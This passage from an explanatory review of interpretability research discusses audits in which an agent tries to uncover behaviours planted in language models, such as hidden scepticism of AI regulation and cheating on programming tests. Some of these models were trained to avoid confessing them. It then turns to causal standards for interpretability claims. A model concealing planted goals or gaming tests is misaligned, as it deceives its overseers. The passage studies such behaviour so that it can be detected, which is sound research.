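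The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and none examined the network's internals.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models given the stronger training. In one favourable case, a model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with prefilling and automatically written prompts.

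The agent often failed to guess correctly even when it had relevant evidence. When a model cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A low success rate can therefore mean that the agent failed to use what a tool found. Allowing ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones, also makes success easier. The success rate doesn't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model.

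These tests should be interpreted differently from tests on compiled or strictly trained networks, because the researchers know which behaviour they planted but not the mechanism that produces it. They chose the training examples, but the weights came from gradient descent. If two investigators both report that a model favours Russia but disagree about how it recognises a relevant question, both count as correct on the benchmark. An investigator can even succeed without explaining the network at all, as the prefilling results show.

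Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in two of their settings by adding ten unrelated examples for every example of the secret.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested similar tools on naturally occurring behaviour. Their system looks for surprising responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and investigates the cause by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

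Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it shifted the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it shifted the rate by at most 15. The agent could also use one of three tools that read activations, all of which had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of two models. The result stayed the same when they changed the agent and had another AI system work overnight on improving the instructions.

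One reason may be that the tools describe what activations contain, so the agent has to infer what causes what. With one tool that describes activations in ordinary language, the causal link appeared explicitly in the output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The experiment provides little evidence about explanations based on patching, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded every tool that intervenes on the model. The agent could have used such a tool to run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. But the result is a reason not to assume that a tool that finds planted behaviours will also explain natural ones.

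### Is usefulness enough?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, tasks that researchers can test now and that resemble the problem they care about. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only if those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which adding a simple direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

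This standard avoids a problem with many of the scores in earlier sections, which is that a circuit can score very well on faithfulness and still have no practical use. A method that finds more hidden behaviours than its rivals does have practical value. The standard also requires a comparison with simple baselines, which often performed better in the audits. Even *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post that criticises the approach, concedes that a slow bet on understanding networks is hard to defend when time is short.

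Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real problem, because a method might rely on something true only of the proxy. For success to be evidence about the real problem, the proxy has to rule out other internal explanations that would work there but fail elsewhere. Their example is probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which did worse when the kind of data changed.

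The audits support this reply. In *AuditBench*, the tools' gains on models trained on documents largely disappeared on models trained on conversations with the stronger training against confession. On those models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. But the researchers discovered this problem by measuring usefulness on more than one kind of model, so it doesn't show that usefulness is the wrong standard. A single proxy is weak evidence, so it is better to use several different ones. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing of this kind partly addresses their concern. They think causal theory can also give researchers a reason to expect failure in particular conditions before they encounter them.

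### Three levels of causal claims

Their theory starts from Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question. *Association* concerns what occurs together, *intervention* concerns what happens on average when someone changes something, and *counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't automatically support claims later in this list.

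Suppose that researchers run three experiments on the carry in a language model and get the results below.

| Level | Experiment and result | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe reads the carry from layer 20 with 99% accuracy. | People can read the carry from this layer. | The model uses the carry to add. |
| Intervention | Swapping a few directions between random pairs of sums gives an IIA of 95%. | For such pairs, these swaps usually change the answer as the carry hypothesis predicts. | These directions are the model's carry, or its only one. |
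| Counterfactual | In one run on 27 + 64, replacing those directions with their values from 18 + 11 changes the answer from 91 to 81. | In this run, the model would have answered 81 with these activations changed. | The same would happen with other sums. |

Joshi and colleagues place interchange interventions and DAS at the second level, because IIA is an average over many pairs of inputs. Their standard for the third level is stricter than the table's. In their view, a patch on one input doesn't establish a counterfactual by itself, because a counterfactual also requires a model of everything that should stay fixed.

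Their objection seems too strict for a single forward pass, which involves no chance, because a researcher can repeat the same run with only the chosen activations changed and observe the result. The objection is stronger when the claim is about the carry rather than a list of activations. To say what the model would have answered "without a carry", the researcher has to decide which activations represent the carry and which should stay as they were.

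Higher-level evidence doesn't solve this problem. Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to Llama for a false carry worth 7. The map also passed at the second level, and each successful swap was a true counterfactual about the patched activations. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the level of evidence and identifiability as separate requirements.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In about 53% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supported. For example, a paper might report a successful probe by writing that a model "encodes" a concept. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" aren't counted as overstatement. Language models did most of the classification, with moderate agreement between them. Joshi and colleagues stress that the result concerns wording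 and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

### What causal representation learning would add

*Causal representation learning* studies when hidden variables can be recovered from data, and which ambiguities remain. Its theorems typically assume that the data contain enough independent variation. If texts always change topic when they become more positive, no method can separate sentiment from topic using those texts alone. One type of sparse autoencoder provably recovers the varying concepts, except for their order and scale, given pairs of texts in which the concepts change in sufficiently varied combinations.

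For addition, such data would have to separate the carry from the last digit of the answer. The sums 27 + 64 = 91 and 20 + 61 = 81 have the same last digit, and their inputs have the same tens digits, but only the first has a carry. Other pairs could keep the carry fixed and change the last digit. If a method were given only pairs in which both changed, it might return a mixture of the two.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real language model. It also covers only recovering the variable, as Joshi and colleagues note, so researchers would still need interventions to test whether the model uses it.

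### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a rule for publications, borrowed from economics. A paper should:

1. state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions under which the evidence singles out the proposed mechanism;
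4. test each core assumption, or state what result would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Researchers studying the carry could state their assumption that the alignment map doesn't join unrelated directions, then test it by fitting the same kind of map to a carry worth 7. If this false version also passed, they would have to withdraw the claim that they had found the carry, but could still report that they had found a way to change the answer.

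Lin and Liu checked ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so in part. One person chose and coded these papers, so the numbers don't show how common the problem is. A second check of 30 papers also found no such section, but this adds almost no evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal a section in the main text.

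The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Its main risk, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is that authors will copy standard paragraphs without testing anything. The fourth requirement is the best protection against this, because authors have to name a result that would count against their claim.

### Who chooses the variables?

The forum post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that all of this begins too late, because a person has to define the variables before causal methods can test relations between them. In an example the post borrows from epidemiology, nobody can answer "Does obesity cause death?" without specifying how a person's weight would change, because surgery, illness and exercise may have different effects. Similarly, "this attention head makes the model truthful" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what counts as truthful.

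The post recommends describing each variable in plain language, having a language model apply the description, and having people check many examples by hand. Researchers should then publish this labelling procedure so that others can dispute it. A reader asked whether methods that find variables without labels avoid the problem. The author replied that these methods still depend on human choices, because people choose the algorithm and how to represent the input.

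The objection is strong for truthfulness but weaker for the carry, which arithmetic defines exactly. Once researchers have fixed the definition and the patch, they can check objectively whether the network outputs 81. But they still chose to look for a carry because people add that way, and even an objective test for it would not have revealed the circles that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama.
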